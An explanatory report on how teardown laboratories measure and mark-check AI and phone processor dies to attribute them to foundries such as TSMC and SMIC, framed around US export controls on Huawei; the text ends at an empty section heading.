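# Teardowns and die analysis for identifying which foundry made an AI chip

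## What a teardown is asked to prove, and why it matters for AI chips

A teardown takes a product apart to identify its components and who made them. For a chip, a laboratory can open the package, photograph the circuits inside, cut through them and measure structures a few tens of nanometres apart (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). The measurements can support an attribution, a reasoned finding about which company manufactured the silicon and by which process. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, sells such analyses. A July 2024 entry in its *Featured Report Analysis* offers a study of a Huawei AI processor, covering its manufacturing process, wiring layers, memory cells and production cost.

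Such findings used to interest mainly competitors and investors, but governments now follow them too because US export rules depend on who makes an advanced chip and for whom.

### Who makes what

Several companies contribute to a single AI chip. A designer works out the circuits. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs, builds them on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon usually 300 mm across. The wafer holds many copies of the design, and a saw cuts it into dies, each carrying one copy. A memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes as storing data and feeding it to the compute engines at high speed. A packaging firm then mounts the processor die and the memory stacks in one package.

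Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, divides this work among many suppliers, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). It buys wafers from foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. It uses CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) technology for packaging, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly and testing. Samsung supplies both wafers and memory, so a supplier's name alone doesn't establish what it made. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2023 that Samsung, Intel, Amkor, JCET and ASE were all expanding alternatives to TSMC's packaging service.

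The name on the package is normally the seller's, and it may not identify everyone who designed the chip. According to Epoch AI, Google develops its AI processors in a long partnership with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium chips with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. A single package or product can also contain chips from several manufacturers. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that a 2023 Huawei phone contained a processor designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon and made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, alongside memory from SK Hynix of South Korea. SK Hynix said that it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the US sanctions and was investigating how its chips got there.

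Markings can also be false. *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, by Helinski, Cole and colleagues, notes that counterfeiters may mark parts from a different manufacturer or from scrapped equipment to match a customer's order.

### A chip in cross-section

The structure of the die provides better evidence. A modern processor die has plain silicon at its base. Rows of thin parallel ridges, called fins, rise from the silicon, and narrow bars, called gates, cross them at right angles. Where a gate crosses a fin, it wraps around three sides of it and forms a transistor, a switch in which the voltage on the gate controls whether current flows along the fin. Engineers call this design a FinFET, for fin field-effect transistor. Small metal plugs, called contacts, connect the transistors to the metal stack above, which consists of layers of wires numbered upwards from M0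 and joined by vertical links.

The spacing of these features is remarkably regular. WikiChip, an online reference on chip technology, gives the figures for N7, the process that TSMC brought into mass production in April 2018:

| Feature in TSMC N7 | Pitch |
|---|---|
| Fins | 30 nm |
| Gates (denser version) | 57 nm |
| Wires, M0 to M4 | 40 nm |
| Wires, M5 to M9 | 76 nm |
| Wires, M10 | 124 nm |
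| Wires, M11 and M12 | 720 nm |

A process node is a named manufacturing recipe, and the number in its name does not describe any dimension of the transistor. TSMC sells N7 as a 7 nm process, but no pitch in the table (the distance from one repeated feature to the same point on the next) is close to 7 nm. WikiChip calls the term "7 nm" "simply a commercial name".

Designers arrange their basic circuits, each a handful of transistors, in rows of standard height. In the dense version of N7, that height is 240 nm, equal to eight fin pitches or six pitches of the finest wiring. A faster version uses 300 nm rows and spaces its gates 64 nm apart. The customer can choose between the versions but cannot set its own dimensions, because the foundry will only manufacture a design that follows its rules. Two dies from rival designers can therefore look completely different from above but share the same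 pitches in cross-section, and a laboratory can use those pitches to attribute the dies to a foundry.

### Why the maker matters

In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce placed Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that cannot receive goods under US export jurisdiction without a licence. The listing left a large gap. According to CSIS, Huawei designed its own replacements for American chips and contracted foundries outside China to make them in plants that relied heavily on American equipment.

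The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in two steps. Its May 2020 rule (Federal Register, 2020) extended the licence requirement to chips that a foreign foundry makes from a Huawei design using equipment derived from specified US technology. If production had started before 15 May, the foundry could still deliver the chips until 14 September. Huawei could also still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the condition that the design be Huawei's. The control now covered chips made with such equipment "no matter from whose design", if the supplier knew that the chip would go into a Huawei product or that Huawei was a party to the sale, for instance as purchaser or end-user. BIS would presume against granting licences, except for items that support only telecoms equipment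 below the 5G level, which it would review case by case.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in stages that match the May rule. On 16 July, it told investors in its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it had taken no new orders and started no production for Huawei since 15 May, and that it did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after 14 September. It confirmed the halt in October. Huawei had been its second-largest client, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020).

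After those dates, what a Huawei product shows depends on which foundry made its die. An SMIC die is evidence that a Chinese foundry can run the process well enough to make at least some working chips. It raises questions about the controls on chipmaking equipment, because every 7 nm fab uses controlled US technology, according to CSIS. (A fab is a single manufacturing plant, and a foundry usually runs several.) A TSMC die is not evidence about SMIC's abilities either way. It raises questions about the controls on chips and how this one reached Huawei. When TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor in 2024, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024) took it as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own.

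That inference is plausible, but the foundry's identity alone doesn't establish it. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possible explanations for TSMC technology in a Huawei product. Huawei might be using up stock from before the cut-off. TSMC might still be manufacturing for Huawei, directly or through a third company. Or SMIC might be able to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone had expected. Old stock could be lawful, new supply would need a licence that BIS was inclined to refuse, and a copy would be a Chinese technical advance. A manufacturing date would test the stockpile explanation, order records would show whether a third company was involved, and only closer measurement could rule out a copy.

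### Six claims, and the evidence for each

The statement "TSMC made this chip for Huawei" can contain as many as six claims, about the process node, the foundry, the individual fab, the date of manufacture, the customer who ordered the die, and the quantity made. These get harder for a laboratory to prove in roughly that order.

Identifying the process node requires measuring the pitches, the height of the standard-cell rows, and the number and spacing of the metal layers. Closely related processes from the same foundry are hard to tell apart. According to WikiChip, TSMC's N7P, a later version of N7, keeps the same design rules and gains speed from changes such as a different fin profile. Pitch measurements alone will therefore not distinguish the two. N7+ differs more from N7, since TSMC prints four critical layers with extreme ultraviolet light and customers have to redo their layouts to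 use it.

To name the foundry, a laboratory has to compare its measurements of the chip with a reference library of measurements from chips whose maker and process it already knows. The library must cover every plausible candidate. The node label doesn't identify the foundry, since TSMC, Samsung and SMIC have all made 7 nm-class chips. Processes in the same class may have clearly different dimensions or nearly identical ones. WikiChip's figures for Samsung's process are a fin pitch of 27 nm, a gate pitch of 54 nm and a pitch of 36 nm for the finest wires, all noticeably tighter than TSMC's N7. US-based GlobalFoundries planned a 7 nm process with the same fin and wire pitches as N7 and a gate pitch only 1 nm smaller. It cancelled the process in 2018, so nobody has to tell the two apart in practice, but such a close match is a good reason to measure more than these three dimensions before naming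 a foundry.

Identifying which of a foundry's fabs made a chip is a different problem. A foundry that runs one recipe in two plants wants identical output from both, so the only differences left are small statistical variations in how the chips behave electrically. Helinski and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, built a test chip to find out whether those variations could identify a plant. Its 512 small measuring circuits were resistors, capacitors, and ring oscillators, which are loops of switches whose speed depends on how the transistors and wires turned out. Two fabs made the chip, and the team measured 159 copies. Most types of circuit were poor guides on their own. The best, a type of capacitor, would have misassigned an estimated 4 per cent of chips, while some of the wiring resistors would have misassigned about 45 per cent, barely better than guessing.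 The team then combined the circuit types in a machine-learning classifier, which assigned up to 157 of the 159 chips, or 98.7 per cent, to the correct fab.

The team achieved that impressive score under conditions that a teardown of someone else's AI chip does not offer. They had designed the measuring circuits into the chip, had samples of known origin from both fabs, and worked at 350 nm, a far coarser technology than any current AI processor uses. One of the two fabs also supplied only a single production lot. The same method separated two lots from the other fab with up to 98.8 per cent accuracy, so part of the apparent difference between fabs may be a difference between lots. *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues, 2016) also used electrical measurements, to distinguish an approved facility's chips from chips of unknown or unwanted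 origin. This kind of evidence comes from measuring many working chips, whereas a cross-section destroys its sample. Without many working chips to measure, the foundry's own production records are the most likely way to identify the plant.

The date of manufacture matters legally because of the 2020 deadlines. In August of that year, TSMC could lawfully deliver a Huawei-designed die if production had begun in April, but needed a licence for an identical one begun in June. A date code on the package records the year and week of packaging, which gives a latest possible date for the die inside but no earliest one. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies ordinarily leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, but a company that keeps a die bank, a stock of finished dies for later packaging, can package a die years after it was made. Dating the die more precisely requires production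 records or marks on the die that give evidence of its age.

Identifying who ordered the die depends mostly on documents. Physical analysis can help if the circuit layout matches a known design, but a match does not reveal who placed the order. The relevant evidence is order and shipping records, the design files the customer gave the foundry, and the companies' own statements, which deserve some caution when the companies face penalties. The August 2020 rule also makes the supplier's knowledge decisive. A foundry that believes it is serving an unrelated customer is in a different legal position from one that knows Huawei is the end-user, even though the dies would look identical under a microscope.

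A teardown is least able to show how many chips were made, because one die proves only that at least one exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* starts from the number of chips sold, adjusts for manufacturing lags and inventory, and converts the result into wafers and memory using the parts in each chip and an assumed yield, the share of output that works. A teardown can supply some of these inputs, notably the number of dies in the package and the area of each, which limits how many fit on a wafer. Sales, wafer orders and yield have to come from company records or market estimates, and uncertainty in those figures carries into the final estimate. For example, an analyst who knows the number of wafers but assumes an 80 per cent yield when the true figure is 40 per cent will count twice as many working dies as the foundry made.

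## Getting samples and reading the markings

All six claims depend on the laboratory having the chip it thinks it has. Anyone can get a phone processor by buying the phone in a shop. Huawei's AI processors are harder to get because they come mounted on cards and in servers, which Huawei sells mainly to large companies.

### Buying the product and recording its history

TechInsights began its 2024 study by buying an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei AI accelerator card for servers, and grinding down its processor. According to heise online, Huawei had published no documentation for the card or the chip. Huawei had reportedly been selling such systems to Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu since 2022, but it denied ever having launched the Ascend 910B. TechInsights therefore could not look up which processor the card contained, so identifying it as a 910B was itself a finding. "The processor from this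 Atlas 300T A2 card" is the safer description because it stays true even if the name is wrong.

The history of a sample limits what anyone can conclude from it. A card from a dealer might be an ordinary production unit, an engineering sample or a repaired board with a replacement chip. A TSMC die in a production unit is evidence about Huawei's supply, but in an early prototype it may only show what Huawei was testing. A good record gives the seller, the date and place of purchase, the serial numbers, and everyone who handled the sample afterwards. It also includes photographs of the chip still soldered to the card, because little links the chip to the card after a technician removes it.

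Public summaries give much less detail about where a chip came from. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* names the phone the chip was taken from, a Huawei Mate 60 Pro. For the Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B, TechInsights (2025) announced only that it had received the processor, without naming the supplier or the product the chip came in.

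Two units of the same model can contain different components. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe SemiAnalysis's teardown of the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. The 12 GB version had Samsung memory. Among the 16 GB Pro Max phones, the laboratory found both Samsung memory and memory from CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. A laboratory that opened a single Pro Max would have found only one of the two suppliers, so analysts have to record which unit each finding came from.

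### From the package to the bare die

Technicians work from the least destructive step to the most destructive. They first photograph the package from every side, using low-angled light for some shots to bring out scratches and shallow engraving, and then X-ray it. X-rays pass through plastic and silicon much more easily than through metal, so the image shows the solder balls, bumps and wiring. Their arrangement indicates roughly how many dies the package holds and where they sit.

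Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. SemiAnalysis used it to infer the size of the memory dies in the CXMT package. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the result fits the known density of CXMT's G4 process, about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre. This supports the CXMT mark on the package, but other manufacturers' "1z" generation of memory has roughly the same density, so the X-ray result alone could not rule out one of their dies under a CXMT label.

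Opening the package is called decapsulation, and the method depends on how the package was built. In many ordinary chips, a hard black plastic called mould compound surrounds the die. Technicians thin the plastic with a laser or a milling tool and dissolve the rest with hot, concentrated nitric or sulphuric acid, which leaves the silicon largely intact. A large AI processor more often has a metal lid glued around its edge. Technicians cut or soften the glue and lift off the lid to expose the processor die and the memory stacks beside it. Mould compound often fills the gaps between them.

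The exposed surface at this point is usually blank silicon. In a flip-chip package, the common type for large processors, the die lies face down so that its wiring can connect directly to the package below. The circuits and any marks on the die are therefore on the hidden side. To reach them, a technician can heat the solder and separate the die, or grind away the package from underneath. The technician can also polish the back of the die and photograph the circuits through it with a near-infrared camera, because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light.

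Memory stacked on top of a phone processor is another obstacle. In the Kirin 9030, a thin wiring layer sits between the two, and SemiAnalysis removed the memory before examining the parts underneath.

Each of these steps can destroy evidence needed later. Cutting off a lid may damage its markings, and grinding too far removes the top metal layer, where designers often place the chip's name. Laboratories therefore keep the lid, photograph each stage and, if they can afford two samples, use one to study the layout and the other for cross-sections.

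### What each mark can show

The packaging firm prints or laser-engraves the marks on a chip's package at the end of production, following the seller's instructions. The designer draws the marks on the die into the layout before manufacture starts, and the foundry prints them along with the circuits. To form each layer, the foundry shines light through a patterned plate called a mask. Every die made with the same set of masks carries the same marks.

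| Mark | Who puts it there | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and part number on the package | Packaging firm, for the seller | The product or product family |
| Date code on the package | Packaging firm | Year and week of packaging |
| Lot code on the package | Packaging firm | The production batch, for anyone who has the firm's records |
| Name, logo or part number on the die | Designer | The design house and the design |
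| Year on the die | Designer | Roughly when the designer finished the layout |
| Revision codes on the die | Designer or foundry, usually one per mask | Which layers have changed since an earlier version |

These marks don't normally identify the foundry. A die marked with HiSilicon's name could come from TSMC or SMIC, because the name is that of the chip's designer.

The large memory companies manufacture their own designs, so the designer's mark on one of their dies also points to the manufacturer. Ahmad and Wagner show a memory die from the Kirin 9030 Pro marked SEC, for Samsung Electronics, and identify the part as Samsung's K4L2E165YD. The CXMT package carried the part number CXDD7JEDM and a date code for week 45 of 2025.

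Die marks are harder to fake than package marks because changing one requires making a new mask before production or visibly damaging the die afterwards. But the designer can put any text on the die, or none. Designers also license blocks of circuitry from other companies, and a name beside one of those blocks may refer only to its supplier.

### The Kirin 9000S and its familiar number

A correct marking can still mislead. The processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, released in September 2023, was marked "Hi36A0 GFCV120". TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes that this resembled the markings on Kirin 9000 processors in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021. TSMC made those earlier chips. WikiChip lists the original Kirin 9000 as Hi36A0V101 and places the 9000S in the same Hi36A0 family. Anyone who matched only the first six characters would have wrongly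 concluded that TSMC made the new chip too.

The rest of the marking had changed. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* reports a different GFCV number from the earlier processors and a different floorplan, the arrangement of functional blocks on the die. The new suffix was a useful warning, but a revised chip from TSMC could equally have had one. TechInsights attributed the die to SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2, by analysing the silicon.

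Another number on the chip led to a more elaborate mistake. According to PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin*, an X user called RGcloudS saw "2035" in a teardown photograph, read it as week 35 of 2020, and concluded that the Kirin 9000S was an old TSMC-made Kirin 9000 under a new name.

This was a reasonable guess, since the number has the form of a date code and week 35 of 2020 ended on 30 August, two weeks before TSMC's last permitted deliveries to Huawei. RGcloudS also calculated that Huawei could have stockpiled 142 million Kirin 9000 chips in three months. SMIC's yield was supposedly below 20 per cent, too low for Huawei to plan on selling 40 million phones.

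The die's design and manufacturing process contradict the theory that it is a renamed Kirin 9000 made by TSMC, whatever "2035" stands for. A renamed Kirin 9000 would have its original floorplan, with processor cores designed by the British company Arm, and the dimensions of TSMC's 5 nm process. TechInsights found a new floorplan with Huawei's own cores, made on SMIC's 7 nm process.

A mark is most useful as a prediction the laboratory can test. If the number on a package is right, the die inside should match the size, floorplan and process dimensions of known examples with the same number. A mismatch means the mark is false, the seller has reused the number, or the laboratory has misunderstood it.

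### Altered and missing marks

Counterfeiters relabel chips, and a company evading export controls might do the same to hide the manufacturer or the customer. Relabelers usually sand off the old mark, coat the surface and add a new mark.

Sanding off the original marking leaves fine parallel scratches. The coating applied afterwards may fill small moulded dimples, differ in texture from the sides of the package, or come off with a solvent. Traces of the original marking sometimes remain visible under angled light. X-rays can expose a false label even when the package looks perfect. If two packages have the same part number and lot code but contain dies of different sizes, at least one label is probably wrong.

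A missing mark is weaker evidence, because companies order blank or privately numbered chips for ordinary commercial reasons, and a designer may leave its name off a die. Signs that someone removed a mark matter more. Scraping a name off a finished die damages the top layer, and the damage is visible under a microscope. If the designer deleted the name before manufacture, there is no damage to find, and only comparison with another version of the chip would reveal the change.

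Relabelling a chip does not affect process identification, because nobody can change the transistor spacing after manufacture. It most weakens claims about the chip's date and customer.

### The laboratories and what they publish

Much of the public evidence about Huawei's chips comes from a few commercial laboratories. TechInsights, based in Ottawa, is the best known. Oakley Capital, the private equity firm that controls it, says on its *TechInsights* page that the company has more than 200 engineers and experts. Under Oakley, TechInsights moved from selling one-off projects to selling subscriptions. It also helps clients show that their patents have value.

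TechInsights often names the foundry and the process in its free summaries but reserves most of the measurements for paying customers. It released its first analyses of the Ascend 910C only to early-access subscribers. The public learned of the TSMC die in the 910B largely through news reports, which gave the conclusion without the data needed to check it.

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis announced a competitor, its Teardown Engineering & Evaluation Lab (STEEL). The lab is in Hillsboro, Oregon, and took 18 months to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Its first public report, on the Kirin 9030, is unusually open. The free part includes dozens of measurements and cross-section images with the width of each view, so readers can check the scale. Ahmad and Wagner warn that the fin dimensions are approximate and come from only a handful of cuts.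 Other material, including the analysis of SMIC's manufacturing steps, is behind a paywall.

This openness may not extend to AI chips. SemiAnalysis plans to release regular free teardowns of phone and personal computer chips, while concentrating on data-centre hardware for its major customers. The teardowns of most interest to export-control officials are therefore the ones it has most reason to reserve for paying customers, though it mentions future teardowns of Ascend processors.

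Commercial interest also affects how laboratories present their results. SemiAnalysis compares SMIC's finest wires favourably with Intel's in a headline, then concedes in the article that the comparison is incomplete and "cherry picked". In the same article, it advertises custom teardowns and criticises TechInsights, which it says has less revenue than SemiAnalysis, has invested too little in equipment after decades without serious competition, and is "currently being sold".

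A rival made those statements, and Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had officially confirmed the sale. Oakley first bought a majority stake in TechInsights in 2017. In 2022 it moved the stake to another of its funds, Fund IV, with the investment firm CVC and TechInsights' management as co-investors. In August 2026 QuotedData, an investment research company, still counted TechInsights as part of Oakley's portfolio.

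Neither Oakley nor TechInsights had announced a buyer for TechInsights by early December 2026. Oakley Capital Investments' *Partial Asset Sale and Q3 2026 Trading update* announced a separate €295 million deal in October, which included part of its interest in Fund IV. Oakley Capital Investments is a listed company that invests in Oakley's funds, so the deal changes who has a share in the fund but does not change the ownership of TechInsights itself.

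Hobbyists publish more freely. SemiAnalysis had not taken apart a Kirin 9020, the 9030's predecessor, so it compared the two using a die photograph by an enthusiast known as Kurnal. Anyone can use such photographs to measure the functional blocks and recognise a reused design. Fin and gate pitches are far too small for an optical microscope, so the photographs cannot show them. Readers also usually have to trust the photographer about where the chip came from.

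Independent replication is rare, but there are some examples. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost*, which is also for sale, provides a separate physical analysis of the Kirin 9000S and agrees with TechInsights that SMIC made the chip on N+2. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis both attribute the Kirin 9030 Pro to N+3, SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process. Agreement between competitors is some evidence that they are right, since each would gain from exposing the other's mistake. It would be stronger evidence if the second laboratory had worked without knowing the first one's answer, and if outsiders could compare both sets of measurements.

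The laboratories have good reasons for some secrecy. Subscriptions fund the samples, microscopes and staff, and few customers would subscribe if the data were public. A seller who supplied a restricted product might face retaliation if the laboratory named them. Publishing every identifying detail could also help other companies hide their suppliers.

These reasons justify withholding the seller's identity and most of the data, but they are less convincing for the few measurements that support a public accusation. A laboratory could publish those measurements, a scaled image and the type of product it opened, and still have a lot left to sell. SemiAnalysis did roughly this with the Kirin 9030, but that report also advertised a new laboratory, and SemiAnalysis may publish less in later ones.

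### China's listing of TechInsights

The risk to suppliers grew on 9 October 2025, when China added TechInsights and 13 other foreign organisations to its Unreliable Entity List. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the listed organisations may not take part in trade related to China or make new investments there. People and organisations in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

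The ban on sending data was unusual. Earlier listings had mainly restricted trade and investment, according to the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). CISTEC believes the Chinese government added the ban with TechInsights in mind. The order also names nine of the company's subsidiaries, including those in Japan, South Korea and the United States, so TechInsights cannot avoid it by buying through them.

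MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce, accused the listed organisations as a group of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not specify which accusations applied to TechInsights. Most of the others were defence or drone companies, which the Taiwan accusation fits most naturally. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) connected the listing with TechInsights' work on Huawei. The timing supports that connection. According to ABS News Service's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025), TechInsights had reported only days earlier that some Ascend processors contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

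Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a record from a group that monitors trade measures, shows China's listing of TechInsights in force with no end date. China has suspended its restrictions on some other companies, and in November 2026 it extended one such suspension until January 2027. Global Trade Alert records that this extension covers 11 entities listed in April 2025, before TechInsights was.

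The listing has not stopped TechInsights from getting Huawei phones. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* predicted this, because the company works outside China and can analyse any device it can get. In January 2026, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series* described a processor from a Mate 80 Pro Max, which Huawei launched the month after the listing.

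A popular phone is easy to obtain, however, because many people can carry one abroad and resell it. AI cards have far fewer owners, and most are companies in China that now break the law if they sell one to TechInsights. TechInsights already had its Ascend 910C by August 2025, so that sample doesn't show what it can get now. It may still be able to buy cards through intermediaries outside China, but each extra dealer makes it harder to tell where a card came from and whether anyone has altered it.

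## Measuring the die: from photographs to cross-sections

After exposing the die, a laboratory starts with a picture of the whole and works down to single transistors. The Kirin 9030 die has an area of about 140 mm², so it is nearly 12 mm across. The images in which Ahmad and Wagner measured its logic cells are 562.5 nm wide, so about 21,000 of them side by side would span the die. A laboratory makes only a tiny fraction of the possible cuts, so it needs a map to decide where to cut.

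*CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on reverse-engineering hardware, describes the usual order of work. Technicians photograph the die, cut a cross-section and measure its structures in an electron microscope. If they have a reference library, they can then identify the process. They strip the die layer by layer only after that, because the cross-section shows the dimensions and materials they need to know to strip it evenly.

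| Technique | What it resolves | What it destroys | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical photograph | Blocks and memory arrays, down to a few hundred nanometres | Often the wiring above the transistors | Measuring the die, recognising a design, planning cuts |
| Layer-by-layer removal | Every wire and transistor, with an electron microscope | The whole die | Recovering the circuit |
| Scanning electron microscopy (SEM) | A few nanometres, at the surface only | Little, but something else must expose the surface | Wiring and the larger pitches |
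| Focused-ion-beam (FIB) cutting | Nothing by itself; it is a cutting tool | A few micrometres around the cut | Exposing a chosen spot, preparing thin slices |
| Transmission electron microscopy (TEM) | Less than a nanometre | The material around the slice | Fins, gates and the finest wires |
| X-ray spectroscopy | Which elements are present, and where | Little beyond the slice | Identifying materials and puzzling structures |
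| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm in three dimensions, at best | The chip's function, usually | Following structures in depth |

### Photographs and floorplans

The measured size of a die depends on which edge is used. TechInsights gives two sets of dimensions for the Kirin 9000S. The die is 10.50 × 10.23 mm measured from the die seals, the protective rings around the circuits, and 10.66 × 10.39 mm including the margin outside them. The areas are 107.4 and 110.8 mm², a difference of 3 per cent, so a comparison of two dies has to use the same edge for both.

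A photograph shows the floorplan, which is the layout of the blocks inside the die's edge. The upper wiring hides most of the blocks, so photographers usually strip it off or take an infrared picture through the back of the die. Memory is the easiest block to recognise because it forms large regular grids. Processor cores appear as several copies of the same irregular shape.

If a familiar block has shrunk, the chip may come from a denser process. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with Kurnal's photograph of the 9020 and found that the middle-sized processor cores had shrunk by about 22 per cent, although their architecture had hardly changed. They attribute most of this to the new process and think the rest probably came from a better layout. A photograph can't show how much each contributed. Even within one chip, memory arrays of the same capacity can differ in area. In the 9020,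 a 128-kibibyte array occupies 0.0477 mm² in one cache and 0.0513 mm² in another because the supporting circuits differ.

For the transistors themselves, a laboratory needs an electron or ion microscope, as *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) notes.

### Taking off the layers

To recover the circuit, technicians remove one layer, photograph what lies underneath, and repeat. They combine chemical etching, plasma etching and polishing, and *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) notes that they can start from either the front or the back. *CRESS* reports that a single layer may need up to 1,000 SEM images, which software then aligns into a mosaic. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research, software then stacks the layers, labels their structures, and extracts a netlist, which lists the transistors and the connections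 between them.

Delayering is slow and easy to get wrong. The technician has to stop each removal at the right depth across the whole die, and a single scratch from a speck of dust can ruin the sample. Delayering makes sense for questions about the circuit, such as whether two dies share a design. For identifying the manufacturing process, a few well-chosen cross-sections are faster and leave most of the die intact.

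### Electron microscopes and ion beams

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and records the electrons that come back. It can resolve details of a few nanometres, but the beam doesn't penetrate far enough to show deeper layers. Physicist Mirko Holler says in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* that building a three-dimensional picture this way requires removing the chip one layer at a time.

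A focused ion beam mills a trench into the die at a chosen point, and an electron microscope, often in the same instrument, photographs the trench wall. The milling ruins only a small area, so one die can supply many cross-sections.

Measuring the smallest features requires a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the sample. The ion beam first cuts out a slice, typically less than 100 nm thick. The technician lifts it out with a fine needle, fixes it to a support and thins it further. The image superimposes everything within the thickness of the slice. If the gates are 57 nm apart and the slice is 50 nm thick, a slice meant to follow one gate may also contain part of the contact beside it, which blurs the edges in the image.

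Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS) uses the same slice. The electron beam knocks electrons out of atoms in the sample, and the atoms emit X-rays with energies characteristic of each element. A detector turns these into a map of where each element is. The map can distinguish a copper wire from a contact made of another metal when they look equally dark in the image.

Commercial laboratories combine these methods. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) uses SEM, TEM and materials analysis to describe the chip from the transistors up to the top wiring. An earlier TechInsights study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, lists the hundreds of steps used to make the 9000S. Such a list is partly a reconstruction, because many steps add temporary material that a later step removes completely.

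### X-ray ptychography

X-rays can penetrate a chip, but no available X-ray lens can focus them finely enough to show a modern transistor. Ptychography produces an image without a lens. The instrument moves the sample through the beam along a fine grid and records a diffraction pattern at each point. The areas lit at neighbouring points overlap, which gives an algorithm enough information to reconstruct the image. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional model.

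Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) set the record resolution for X-ray imaging of a chip, 4 nm, in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*. They imaged a commercial 7 nm-class chip, which Flaherty, in *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*, identifies as an AMD processor. The X-ray beam wobbled slightly during each exposure and blurred the result, so they replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, sorted these by beam position, and added together those that matched. The finished model shows individual transistors.

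The sample was less than 5 µm in diameter and covered about one seven-millionth of the area of a die the size of the Kirin 9030. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to an hour. But a follow-up by Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), still gives the resolution as 4 nm. It also acknowledges that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale inspection and that electron microscopes can resolve finer detail.

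Researchers call the method non-destructive, although the team had to cut the tiny sample out of the chip with an ion beam. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) uses the word in a limited sense for a related X-ray method. Preparation stops the chip from working, but the imaging leaves the sample intact, so the measurement can be repeated.

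X-ray laminography tilts a flat chip in the beam, so nobody has to cut a pillar out of it. Paul Scherrer Institute's *3d imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a test on a full 16 nm-class chip. The researchers scanned a 300 × 300 µm area at low resolution, then chose a region 40 µm across and imaged it at a resolution of 18.9 nm. That is fine enough to show much of the wiring but too coarse to separate fins 30 nm apart.

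The number of photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, so going from 18.9 nm to 4 nm would take about 500 times as many. In practice, this means using a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Commercial laboratory scanners reach only 300 nm to 1 µm, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), whose own laboratory instrument resolved 160 nm features.

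Recent work has not always used advanced chips either. *BeST* (2026) tested a new reconstruction method on a 40 nm-class microcontroller thinned from the back. A TEM slice remains the better choice for identifying the process behind an AI chip. Ptychography is more useful for tracing how structures connect in depth, or for imaging a piece of an irreplaceable sample before slicing that piece.

### The critical dimensions

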